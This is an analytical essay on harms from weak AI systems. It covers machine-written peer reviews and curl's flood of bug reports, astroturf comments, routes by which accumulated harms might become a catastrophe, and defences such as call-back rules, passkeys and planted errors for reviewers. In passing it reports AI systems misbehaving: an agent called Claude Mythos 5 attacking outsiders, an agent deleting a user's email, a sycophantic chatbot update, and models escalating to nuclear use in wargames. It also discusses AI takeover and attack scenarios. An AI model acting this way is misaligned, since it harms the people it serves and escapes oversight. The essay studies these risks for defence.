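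The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the leading AI conferences, received 19,525 papers for its 2026 meeting. Pangram Labs, which makes a detector of machine-written text, scanned the papers and their reviews. It classed 1% of the papers and 21% of the reviews as entirely machine-written, according to a summary of Nature's *Major AI conference flooded with peer reviews written fully by AI*. If the detector was right, machines wrote about 16,000 of the reviews, and reviewers were more willing than authors to hand over the whole job. An author who receives a long, detailed review can no longer assume that anybody has read the paper.

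ICLR allowed authors and reviewers to use language models but reminded them that they had to disclose any use and take responsibility for the result (ICLR, 2025). The organisers then ran two detectors on the reviews. When both flagged a review as entirely machine-written, the organisers told the area chair, a senior researcher who supervises a group of papers, to consider this when judging the review's quality.

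The organisers treated invented references more severely. A program looked up each paper's references in bibliographic databases and on the web. It raised many false alarms, so at least three people examined every paper it flagged. The organisers rejected every paper confirmed to contain invented references and let the authors appeal. In their own retrospective, the organisers consider that the final programme met ICLR's established standards, but acknowledge that the area chairs had an unusually large workload.

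### From worthless reports to too many good ones

The most detailed record of overload comes from curl, a free program for transferring data that is built into a vast number of devices and other programs. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, publishes figures on the security reports that strangers send in. Curl began paying rewards for genuine vulnerabilities in 2019 and had paid more than $90,000 for 81 of them by the summer of 2025. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), Stenberg wrote that about 20% of submissions were by then "AI slop" and only about 5% were genuine vulnerabilities. The maintainers recognised some machine-written reports by reading them but had no reliable way to identify the others.

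Each report took three or four people between half an hour and three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 person-hours in total. If one report in 20 was genuine, the team spent 30 to 240 person-hours per real vulnerability. Some members had about three hours a week to work on curl.

Stenberg first tried less drastic remedies, according to the software news site LWN. He made reporters declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped a little. On February 1, 2026, curl stopped paying rewards.

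In April, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that slop was no longer a problem. The share of reports that turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities had recovered to 15% or 16%. Removing the reward may have helped, but reporters were also using better tools, and we can't tell the two effects apart from the timing. The number of reports had also doubled, and in May Stenberg put it at more than one a day (quoted in Willison, 2026). At these rates, the project would receive about one report of a genuine vulnerability a week, compared with about one every ten weeks in mid-2025.

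curl was in the situation described in the last row of the table, and screening could not solve the problem. The project stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July, except from customers who paid for support (*curl summer of bliss*, 2026). Since October 26 it has handled less serious vulnerabilities in public so that outsiders can share the work, although this gives attackers slightly more time to use those flaws before a corrected version comes out. On November 5, an Anthropic service that scans free software sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* reports that the team confirmed five. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs at all, and one had the problem backwards, so its suggested correction would have created the flaw it described.

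The argument about weak systems has to distinguish between the two floods of reports. The 2025 slop came from models that could imitate a vulnerability report without finding a vulnerability, and it was bad enough to end a programme that had worked for six years. The 2026 reports come from much stronger tools. The people submitting them rarely name the tools, but a small free model probably would not have found most of these bugs.

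### Public comments, then and now

In June 2025 the air pollution authority for much of Southern California voted on a plan to put fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. It usually receives a handful of comments on an item, but this time it received tens of thousands of emails. More than 20,000 emails opposing the plan came through CiviClick, which sells what it calls an AI-powered advocacy platform. The board rejected the plan 7 to 5.

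The Los Angeles Times uncovered the campaign in an article that Government Technology republished as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. That headline is not fully supported by the evidence. Nobody outside the campaign knows how it used AI, and the consultant who ran it maintains that it helped real residents voice their concerns. The board also faced pressure from a federal prosecutor who threatened to sue and from about 250 people at its meeting, many of whom opposed the plan because of its cost.

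The authority became suspicious of the emails' language and technical data, so it asked a small sample of the senders, roughly 175 according to Planning Magazine, whether they had written them. Five people replied, and three of them knew nothing about the message sent in their name. Even if those five were typical, their replies are consistent with anywhere from about 15% to 95% of the messages being fake. State lawmakers have asked California's attorney general to investigate, according to CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign* (2026).

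Institutions can be flooded with fake text even without language models. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies produced about 8.5 million of them in support of repeal, and a college student who opposed repeal submitted 7.7 million under invented names. Simple software generated one batch of more than a million comments by swapping phrases for synonyms in a template, which made each comment look different to a casual reader.

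An analyst could still expose that batch because the sentences all had the same structure. A language model can write each comment from scratch, which removes this clue. It can also produce fakes that a template with swapped synonyms can't, such as a plausible report of a memory error in curl or a legal complaint that fits one person's dispute with her bank. Models have made less difference to bulk comments. The FCC's comments were fraudulent because of the names on them, and a campaign still has to get names from somewhere.

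### Fees, identity checks and screening

Institutions have faced floods of paper before, and they can replace effort with another signal, the simplest being a refundable fee. Curl's rewards for valid reports averaged about $1,100, so a machine-written guess with a 1% chance of being right would earn an average of $11. If curl charged a $20 fee and returned it only for valid reports, each guess would instead lose about $9 on average. A skilled researcher who is right half the time would still gain an average of $540 per report. The fee would test people's confidence in their reports rather than the time they spent on them, which is arguably the better test.

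Stenberg considered such a fee and thought it hostile for a project that wants to be open to everyone. It would shut out a student who can't pay across borders or can't risk losing $20 if they're wrong. Fees also don't always prevent a surge in submissions. American federal courts already charge several hundred dollars to open a civil case, and waive this for people who can't afford it, but the number of self-represented cases rose anyway. *The New Pro Se* notes that the poorest litigants don't clearly account for the rise.

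Identity checks would have stopped most of the false comments of 2017, and the Californian authority is considering some form of human verification. Bans would also have worked better at curl if new accounts had been harder to open. But identity checks exclude people with a reason to stay anonymous, such as an employee who comments on a rule her employer opposes. Many people who send reports to curl use pseudonyms, and Stenberg doesn't mind. Identity checks also don't show whether a person cares about what he has signed. They would catch the invented accounts of an agent like Claude Mythos 5, but would pass 20,000 real residents who each clicked once to sign a machine-written letter.

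Software screening works best when there is a fact to check. A program can look up a cited case or paper in seconds, and Hicks describes free tools that let self-represented people check their own filings before submitting them. Judging whether text sounds machine-written is much less reliable. It also flags the wrong people, such as a researcher who has a model correct her English, which is why ICLR did not punish anyone based on a detector alone. Even ICLR's reference checker flagged papers whose authors had translated a foreign title into English. Three human readers could correct those mistakes, but if an employer lets a detector reject applications outright, nobody reviews the rejections.

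So far, the quality of submissions has recovered more than institutions' capacity to read them. Invented citations in court seem to be declining, and slop has practically vanished from submissions to curl, both at least partly because models improved. But the workload has not fallen. Self-represented cases are still not ending any sooner, and in October Stenberg described curl's main maintainers as "strained, overloaded and brought to the brink". None of these institutions has collapsed, but several cope by asking more of the same few people or by closing temporarily.

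Pausing reports in July caused curl few problems. The team knows of no emergency during the pause, and no company bought a support contract to get around it. On September 15, a researcher at Anthropic reported one of the worst flaws in curl in years, which could in rare conditions let a hostile server run its own code on a user's machine. The team confirmed it within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks. If the report had come ten weeks earlier, during the pause, it would have had to wait until August 3.

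## Could harms of this kind add up to a catastrophe?

None of the harms described so far comes close to a catastrophe. It would take about 1,900 schemes the size of Robodebt, with no victims in common, to affect a tenth of humanity. A catastrophe would therefore have to come from something other than the simple accumulation of such harms. Small harms might weaken societies until another disaster overwhelms them. A single error might occur somewhere as dangerous as a nuclear command post. Or people might respond so carelessly to a hostile system that it could cause a catastrophe without being very capable.

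### AI that makes other disasters worse

The most modest argument about accumulation is that AI could contribute to a catastrophe without causing one itself. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) propose that AI systems already in use can make other disasters more likely or harder to handle. They borrow the idea of a risk factor from the philosopher Toby Ord. The usual example is a war between great powers, which might not end civilisation but could push the countries involved towards nuclear or biological weapons.

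One of their cases is a pandemic. Containing one depends on people wearing masks, staying at home and getting vaccinated, and so on whether they trust the officials who ask them to. Ranking systems that promote false or divisive posts may erode that trust, even if they are only narrow learned systems.

A causal path can exist and still have very little effect. The experiments on social media feeds found at most small shifts in how people felt about their opponents, and nobody has traced an effect of that size to deaths in an epidemic. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen also deliberately left out AI's benefits, so their paper can't show whether AI makes pandemics more dangerous on balance.

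A small effect could still matter because the disaster is so large. Suppose, with invented figures, that a pandemic that kills 100 million people has a 3% chance of happening this century, and that mistrust spread by AI raises this to 3.3%. That adds 300,000 deaths on average. But AI would only be making an existing danger a tenth worse, which is less than most people mean by an AI catastrophe.

### When disruptions feed on one another

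In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) proposes an "accumulative" hypothesis, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken a society's ability to recover until some event triggers an irreversible collapse.

She illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fabricated material has made rational public debate almost impossible, and criminals use networks of hijacked household devices to attack infrastructure. A cyberattack then cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments busy with trouble at home can't coordinate a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

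No AI system in this story has to be superintelligent, but many are far from weak. They maintain and improve themselves, and they help laboratories with minimal expertise develop deadlier pathogens. The story is evidence that a catastrophe might not need one all-powerful machine, but it doesn't show that weak machines would be enough.

Whether disruptions die out or keep growing depends on how many more each one causes. If each causes 0.5 more on average, 100 initial disruptions produce 200 in all (100 + 50 + 25 and so on). If each causes 0.9 more, the total is 1,000, and at 1 or more it grows without limit. This is why a society could become more fragile for years with little visible increase in disruptions. Going from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the total only from 200 to 250, but going from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles it to 2,000.

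Nobody knows what this number is for a modern society, or how much weak AI adds to it. Kasirzadeh leaves the critical thresholds to later research and acknowledges that models of such feedback still need testing against history and experiments. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, divides a similar argument into three claims: AI will cause several kinds of harm, the harms will make one another much worse, and the result will be an existential catastrophe. The evidence from welfare offices and courts supports the first claim. Such harms might interact, for example if software raises false debts while machine-written complaints delay the court that could cancel them. Bales argues only that the model is plausible enough to explore, and he assumes AI that equals or exceeds human performance at many tasks.

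Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios such as Kasirzadeh's include only the feedback that makes matters worse and leave out how people react to harm, through protests, political movements and refusal that might stop it. This is slightly unfair to Kasirzadeh, who does mention self-correction but assumes that it weakens as the harms build up. Jedlička also thinks that conflict over AI could itself cause some of the worst upheavals.

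It is also unclear whether a collapse would be permanent, since past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed when a local outbreak disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that trouble spreads quickly, but economies and supply chains largely recovered, so it gives little reason to think the damage would be irreversible.

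### Losing influence without a collapse

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower path to catastrophe, on which the economy might even thrive. It argues that governments and markets serve people fairly well because they need people. Roughly 60% of US national income pays for labour, and a state funded by taxes on its citizens' work has a reason to keep them healthy and reasonably content. If machines did the work, the state could tax AI companies' profits instead and would have less reason to listen to voters. The companies could meanwhile use their wealth to shape laws and public opinion in favour of replacing more people. Anyone who refused to replace people would lose to competitors who did. Eventually, people might have too little influence to secure even their basic needs.

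The gradual disempowerment argument depends on machines outcompeting people in almost every role, including decision-making, art and companionship. A ranking system or a small language model can't do that. The argument is therefore a forecast about continuing progress, and evidence about weak systems is relevant to its early steps at most.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for one such step in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. It searched for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which a user handed over moral judgements or personal decisions. Severe potential for distorted beliefs was the most common severe kind, and it appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. Some users asked Claude to write romantic messages word for word, including the emojis, and to tell them how many hours to wait before sending them. A few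 later regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for these effects, so training on user approval might encourage more of them.

The researchers mostly measured how a conversation could affect someone, because they seldom saw what happened afterwards. They also studied Claude, which is not a weak model. Someone who lets a chatbot direct their courtship can still vote, strike and change jobs. Sharma and colleagues suggest that teams of people and AI with distorted values might outcompete people working alone, which would connect private habits to the economy, but they did not test this.

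### One trusted error in a dangerous place

Of the ways a catastrophe could begin, a false alarm requires the least capable system. On September 26, 1983, the Soviet Union's satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a malfunction because he thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, ground radar had not confirmed the launch, and he did not fully trust the new system.

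Petrov could not launch anything himself. For a war to follow, he would have had to report the attack as real, his superiors would have had to believe him, and the Soviet leaders would have had to order a strike before radar showed that there was no attack. The case shows that simple machinery can raise a false alarm, but not how likely the later steps were.

Petrov distrusted the warning system partly because it was new. An officer who had watched a better system perform well for 20 years would have had less reason to doubt it. Suppose a serious false alarm occurs once in ten years and has a one-in-1,000 chance of getting past every later check. The chance of an accidental war is then about 1% per century. If a better system halves the number of false alarms, but officers trust it so much that each alarm is ten times as likely to get through, the chance rises to about 5%. These figures are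 invented, but the complacency experiments give some reason to worry that a more reliable system could increase the risk.

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, people did act on a machine's mistakes. The American Patriot air-defence system, which identified targets largely by fixed rules, classified a British Tornado jet as a missile heading for its radar. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen. Ten days later, another false missile report led Patriot crews to shoot down a US Navy jet, killing its pilot.

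The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that the army had trained Patriot operators to trust the software. It also noted that the war involved nine engagements with ballistic missiles and some 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. With so few missiles and so many friendly aircraft, even a very accurate system is dangerous. A system that mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile would raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be wrong.

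In the 2003 Patriot shootdowns, a simple system's errors led people to make lethal decisions, but the harm was limited to three deaths. The 1983 error could have led to a catastrophe, but a person stopped it. A catastrophe would require people to act on an error, as they did in 2003, when the stakes are as high as they were in 1983.

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement leaves open how much software may influence what those humans believe. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, imagines an AI that officially only advises a company, but whose advice has never been wrong, so nobody will risk their job by going against it. A general with ten minutes to interpret a warning could be similarly reluctant to overrule an AI's advice.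 *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that human control over military systems may shrink in steps so subtle that nobody notices until people have already given up their authority.

Language models could also give bad advice during a crisis. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, play the leaders of invented countries. All five escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The experiment is relevant here because these models are weak by current standards. But models played every country, so the experiment did not test whether experienced officers would follow such advice.

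Accumulated harms could make a false alarm more dangerous. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that an AI arms race between nuclear powers would raise tensions and so make a first strike more likely. Leaders who already expect an attack are also more likely to believe a warning of one. Petrov's alarm came less than four weeks after Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner, when relations with the United States were very bad.

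### A hostile system and a careless response

Stories about AI takeovers usually pit a brilliant machine against a fairly competent civilisation. *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* (2026), an essay by Kendiukhov, argues that people should also prepare for a moderately intelligent machine and an incompetent civilisation. ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence.)

Kendiukhov's evidence is a list of blunders. At OpenAI, a coding error reversed the reward for a model in training, which taught it to produce the most sexually explicit text it could. The staff were asleep and noticed only when training had finished. A director of alignment at Meta connected an agent to her email and had to run to her computer to stop it from deleting her messages. He then imagines AI systems and human sympathisers working on a supervirus. The work is slow, and they even document some of it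 on public blogs. Some people object but have no power, while those in power are busy, have come to believe the concern is exaggerated, or are taking part.

The AI systems in this story are "slightly-above-human-level in relevant domains" and can do original science. They are much less capable than a superintelligence, and frontier agents may already match them in some fields. But they are still well beyond the systems that wrote scam messages or calculated false debts.

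The blunders show that AI companies can be careless, but not that governments would ignore a supervirus. Australian officials disregarded warnings about Robodebt for years, but the errors harmed other people, whereas a pandemic would threaten the officials too. The attack by Claude Mythos 5 is evidence for both sides, because the safeguards were off but the maintainer still refused the malicious code.

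Sotala's earlier *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* lowers the threshold in another way. Much of the literature asks whether an AI could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough power to dominate the world. Sotala proposes a "major strategic advantage", meaning enough power to threaten a catastrophe, and counts anything that kills at least ten million people as a catastrophe. That is about 0.1% of humanity, so this threshold is much lower than harm to a large share of humanity. A system might reach it by being good at one thing, such as hacking, manipulating people or biological warfare. Sotala writes that such capabilities could emerge anywhere between "narrow AI" and superintelligence. How good the system would have to be depends on the world's defences.

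Sotala argues that an AI might attack even when it will probably lose, because it may have rivals. If it has a 5% chance of success today but only 2% next year, because another AI is likely to act first, it does better by attacking now. The attack could fail and still kill millions, so a catastrophe does not require world domination. This reasoning is sound, but an AI that can weigh its chances against its rivals' and choose when to attack is a capable strategist. Sotala does not show that a weak system would plan a catastrophe.

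The best reply to Kendiukhov's essay came from a reader, who argued that AI development relies on chip factories, laboratories and a working internet, and that moderately able systems are more likely to wreck these than to kill everyone. The reader imagines systems that are good at hacking but bad at writing secure code. They fill the internet with scams and faulty software until people go back to paper and chip production mostly stops. AI development would then halt before anyone built more dangerous systems.

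This argument is persuasive against extinction, since killing every human is much harder than disrupting an industry. It is weaker against catastrophe, because a disaster that closed the world's chip factories might also kill a great many people, and an engineered virus could spread without damaging any factories.

### The case that societies will cope

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case for expecting societies to keep control. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed societies over decades, giving people time to adjust. They accept that AI may increase inequality, erode trust and help authoritarian governments, and they consider such harms more important than catastrophic ones. But they think these harms are unlikely to be existential, and they note that Kasirzadeh's scenario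 still relies heavily on cyberattackers.

They respond to the worry about mediocre systems with too much access by arguing that an organisation will see how a system performs on less critical work before trusting it with anything consequential. If a robot told to fetch paperclips quickly stole them, an organisation would stop using it long before putting it in charge of a factory.

Past cases also support their view. American garment factories, meatpackers, steamboats, mines and airlines all went through periods when companies competed by neglecting safety. Companies could do this because workers and customers suffered the consequences, and the practice ended when regulation made the companies bear those consequences themselves. After automated trading contributed to a sudden stock-market crash in 2010, regulators introduced automatic trading halts. Among self-driving car companies, the cautious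 Waymo pulled ahead, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its division.

A critic of the accumulation argument can fairly say that societies notice harms and correct them, and that a gradual process gives them many chances to do so. The evidence about weak systems supports much of this. OpenAI withdrew an update that made ChatGPT flatter users within days of releasing it, Facebook eventually stopped ranking posts higher for angry reactions, and even Australia's Robodebt scheme ended.

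Two of the arguments are weaker for simple software than for advanced AI. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that most of about 50 systems for predicting people's behaviour, in areas such as criminal justice and child protection, use decades-old statistical methods. They take this as a sign that institutions adopt AI slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. But it also means that institutions already let quite simple systems influence decisions in these areas. Good performance on routine work is an imperfect test, because it also leads people to stop checking.

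The historical corrections nearly all came after people had been hurt. Regulators could learn from steamboat explosions because each one left the rest of the country intact. Learning from mistakes works when the harm is visible, people can tell what caused it, and enough survives to try again. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that regulators have been slow with social media, where causes are hard to establish, and they explicitly leave out military AI. Their case is therefore strongest against a gradual collapse, and it does not address a false alarm in a nuclear command post. They also present their forecast as the median outcome, and a catastrophe could be unlikely enough to fit that forecast and still be worth preventing.

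### Would fixing human failings be enough?

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs an "argument from human frailty" from AI sceptics' remarks in the media. It holds that if weak AI is dangerous mainly because people are careless, gullible or greedy, then those failings are the whole problem. The argument runs roughly as follows.

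1. AI can pose an existential risk only in combination with human failings.
2. If so, reducing those failings reduces the risk.
3. We have good reasons to reduce them anyway.
4. If all this is true, there is little need to spend much on scenarios about superintelligence.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt the opening premise. Separate groups of researchers might each act sensibly and still produce results that are dangerous when combined. A defender of the premise can reply that failing to foresee the combination was itself a human failing. But if every harm from technology counts as a human failing, the premise is true by definition and doesn't help anyone decide what to fix.

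The last step doesn't follow either. Societies can work on both problems, and they may need to study the extreme scenarios to find out which failings matter most. Some failings may also be impossible to fix. Leading experts disagree so sharply about the danger that at least one camp must be badly wrong, which gives reason to doubt humanity's ability to manage it. And if a superintelligent system did pose an existential risk, people would probably get only one chance to respond correctly.

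The evidence about weak systems adds a further reason for doubt. It shows that a system with little ability can do harm when people are careless, but not that a far more able system would need them to be careless. Greater care might therefore stop the weak system and not the able one. Swoboda and colleagues do accept the sensible core of the argument, that reducing ordinary human failings would prevent many serious harms from AI.

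### Which links have evidence behind them

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) requires a separate argument for each step from an initial failure to an existential outcome, because evidence for one step doesn't support the others. The table applies that standard to the routes.

| Route | Least able system it needs | What has happened | What remains conjecture |
|---|---|---|---|
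| AI worsens another disaster | Narrow learned system | Feeds have promoted anger and misinformation | The effect is large enough to change how a disaster turns out |
| Harms multiply until society collapses | A mixture that includes able agents | Separate harms have occurred, and shocks have spread worldwide | The harms outrun correction, and the collapse is permanent |
| People lose their influence | AI better than people in almost every role | Some users hand personal decisions to a chatbot | Whole populations lose control and cannot regain it |
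| One trusted error starts a war | Rule-based software | Warning systems have raised false alarms, and crews have killed people because of them | Leaders with nuclear weapons act on such an error |
| A hostile system meets a careless response | AI slightly above human level in some fields | A frontier agent has attacked outsiders, and AI companies have made careless mistakes | Authorities ignore a mass threat until it is too late |

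The trusted error, in which people act on a system's mistake because they trust it, has the best evidence and is the only route by which a weak system could plausibly set off a catastrophe directly. The step that has not yet happened is a bad decision under pressure, which requires no new technology. People have so far avoided making that decision, but the record is short, and though reassuring, it is weak evidence of how leaders will behave once they have relied on better warning systems for decades. Much of the catastrophe would still come from the weapons, which could kill on the same scale if a human analyst made the mistake.

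The accumulation argument is well supported only in its modest form, in which AI makes other disasters somewhat worse by an unknown amount. The scenarios of irreversible collapse, gradual disempowerment and a hostile system all rest on conjecture at the steps that matter most. The last two also assume abilities that weak systems don't have.

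## Which defences work?

Large trials have found that training staff to recognise fraud achieves little, although many organisations do it and it is easy to arrange without changing their procedures. Better defences tend to work even when the victim believes the swindler. When people supervise a machine, the difficulty is keeping them attentive rather than protecting them from lies.

### Training people to spot a fake

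In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), Ho, Mirian and colleagues tested phishing training, the usual remedy, at UC San Diego Health. Over eight months in 2023, the organisation sent more than 19,500 employees one simulated phishing email a month, using ten different emails in all. It randomly assigned the employees to five groups. In four groups, anyone who clicked the link saw a page of advice, which was either plain text or an interactive exercise, and either general or specific to that email. In the control group, the link led to an ordinary error message.

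Training lowered the share of employees who clicked on phishing links by an average of 1.7 percentage points. The pretext used in the email had a much larger effect, as the results for half of the emails show.

| Pretext | Clicked: control group | Clicked: the four trained groups |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password reset | 1.6% | 1.5% to 2.4% |
| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.0% to 1.3% |
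| Document to sign | 11.1% | 9.8% to 10.2% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4% to 20.1% |
| Change to the vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9% to 32.0% |

The effect was small partly because hardly anyone received the training. Employees saw the advice only if they clicked, and about 10% did in a typical exercise. Those who clicked completed only 24% of the sessions, so each exercise fully trained about one employee in 40. Employees could close the page and return to work, and more than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds. Fatigue doesn't explain the low completion rate, since employees completed their first session about as often as later ones.

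Employees who finished an interactive session were 19% less likely to click on a later email, but they may already have been more careful. Employees who had just taken the compulsory annual security course clicked about as often as those who had taken it a year earlier.

An earlier trial at another company was even less encouraging. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) reports that 801 employees in the half of the workforce that received training clicked on two or more emails, compared with 647 in the other half. Overconfidence may be one reason, since a follow-up, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), found signs of it among trained employees. According to Ho and colleagues, training in the follow-up helped slightly, but no more than an email threatening consequences for the next click. Much of the benefit may therefore come from reminding employees about phishing rather than from what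 the training teaches.

The San Diego training made an employee about 9.5% less likely to click. Even a real improvement of this size does little to stop an attacker who needs only one victim. In the example of a fraudulent message sent to 300 employees, it would lower the attacker's chance of fooling at least one from 95% to about 93%.

### Procedures that work on a deceived person

Under a call-back rule, an employee who receives a payment request must ring the person who supposedly sent it, using a number from the company's own records. The video call had removed the Arup finance employee's doubts, but if a rule had made him ring headquarters anyway, the real chief financial officer would have said he had not ordered any payment. More convincing fake faces and voices don't defeat this check, because the call goes to the real person. Families can use the same check when a caller claims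 to be a grandchild who needs bail money.

The rule costs little. If a call takes ten minutes of a $60-an-hour employee's time, the $25.6 million that Arup lost would pay for more than two million calls. The rule is weakest when a company allows exceptions. Fraudsters typically insist that a transaction is urgent and secret, and if senior managers can waive the call, fraudsters can ask for a waiver on those grounds.

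Login methods can offer similar protection. An ordinary password is stolen as soon as someone types it into a fake site. A six-digit code sent to a phone is only slightly better, since the fake site can ask for the code too and pass it to the real site within seconds. Passkeys and hardware security keys avoid this problem.

1. When a customer registers with her bank, her device creates a secret key and stores it with the bank's web address.
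2. When she logs in, the bank's site sends a random number for the device to sign with the key.
3. The browser tells the device which address it is really visiting. The device signs only if that address matches the stored one.

A passkey works only at the real site's address, so on a lookalike site the device has no key to use. Even a customer who is certain that the site is genuine has nothing to type in, because she has never seen the key. Most recent phones can store passkeys at no extra cost, and a separate hardware key costs a few tens of dollars. The protection is much weaker if the bank still accepts a password from customers who have lost their key, or if its help desk will reset an account for a convincing caller. Passkeys also don't protect against romance-baiting, in which the victim logs in to her real bank and sends the money herself.

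Delaying a large payment can help protect a victim who trusts the scammer, but only if the bank uses the delay to intervene. A woman who has trusted her online partner for two months will still trust him tomorrow, but by then her bank can check the account due to receive the money or have a specialist ring her. Some British banks now hold riskier payments. Stopping the payment matters because money is hard to get back. Banks recovered only 16% of the value of reimbursable claims, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), a review of British rules on payment fraud. ("APP" stands for authorised push payment, one that the victim makes personally.) Banks introduced these holds alongside other controls, so the effect of the holds alone is unknown. Holds also delay honest customers' payments, though the review found little evidence of serious harm from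 this.

### Keeping a reviewer alert

Warnings about over-reliance had little effect on Skitka's students, so researchers have tried changing the reviewer's task instead, for example by making reviewers commit to a judgement before they see the machine's answer. *Who Goes First?* (2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists and a narrow learned system that flagged problems in X-rays of animals. Eleven saw the flags from the start, while the other eight recorded their own diagnoses first and could then revise them.

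Radiologists who saw the system's flags from the start agreed with 71% of them, compared with 65% for those who judged first. Judging first took no longer and made little difference to accuracy (90% against 91%). On findings that experts seldom dispute, those who judged first did somewhat better when the system was wrong (66% against 62%) and somewhat worse when it was right (94% against 96%). They were less influenced by both good and bad advice, and revised only 70 of 10,560 judgements. Because the system alone scored 94%, this independence helped little here, though it would help more with a less accurate system. With 19 participants, all of these differences are uncertain.

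*To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested several ways of making people think before they accept a machine's recommendation. These reduced reliance on wrong recommendations more than explanations did, but they mostly helped people who enjoy thinking hard. Better displays may not be enough either. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new screen that set out an agent's assumptions helped people find the agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

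Real bombs are so rare that airport screeners could go a whole career without seeing one, and people miss rare things more often than common ones. Software at many airports therefore projects pictures of guns, knives and bombs onto the X-ray images of real bags, as *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains. The software then tells the screener whether they caught the fake. Supervisors can use the results to see who needs more training.

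In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested whether planted items help people find real ones. Students looked for a rare T or O among similar letters. In one experiment, planting known targets raised the share of other targets found from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no significant rise in false alarms. But when all the planted targets were the same letter, students improved only at finding that letter. Eye-tracking suggested that they improved because they looked earlier at shapes resembling the planted targets, not because they looked at more of the display.

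The same method could suit an office that reviews a machine's decisions. In the invented comparison of two systems, the more accurate one made 50 errors in 10,000 decisions, and its reviewer caught 30% of them. If the agency planted 150 files with known errors, errors would become about as common as with the less accurate system, and the reviewer would have 1.5% more to read. If this restored the catch rate to 90%, only five real errors would pass instead of 35. If it raised the rate by only 8 percentage points, as it did for the students, 31 would still pass. The students also saw one planted display for every three real ones, which is far more than most offices could manage. The planted errors would also have to resemble the real ones, because a Robodebt reviewer who had practised on typing mistakes might still have overlooked a fruit picker's averaged income.

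Even if planted errors did not improve reviewers' attention, they would show an agency what share of errors its reviewers catch, which is the kind of evidence Green wants. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes both planted faults and judging first for people who review AI's work on software. It points out that an operator who never overrules a machine known to make errors is not really reviewing it. Both measures are still proposals for this kind of work.

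Reviewers must also remain able to do the job without the machine. Some regulators already require practice. To keep an active licence, an American reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter, and an airline pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show why an organisation might let such practice lapse. In its example, an organisation with an excellent automatic checker catches 99.3% of errors while the checker works, but stops practising and catches only 21.5% when the checker first fails. With a poorer checker, the organisation keeps practising and catches 86.8% of errors while the checker works and 75.0% when it first fails. Requiring the organisation with the excellent checker to be able to catch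 at least half of the errors during any failure would add about 15% to its costs. These figures come from the model's assumptions, so they illustrate the danger but do not estimate its size.

### When adding a person makes the result worse

Even an alert reviewer can lower accuracy if the machine is better at the task. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

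Combining people with the AI gave better results than either alone, by 0.46 standard deviations, when people outperformed the AI, but worse results than the AI alone, by 0.54 standard deviations, when the AI outperformed people. Both patterns appeared in an experiment that used the same method for different tasks.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
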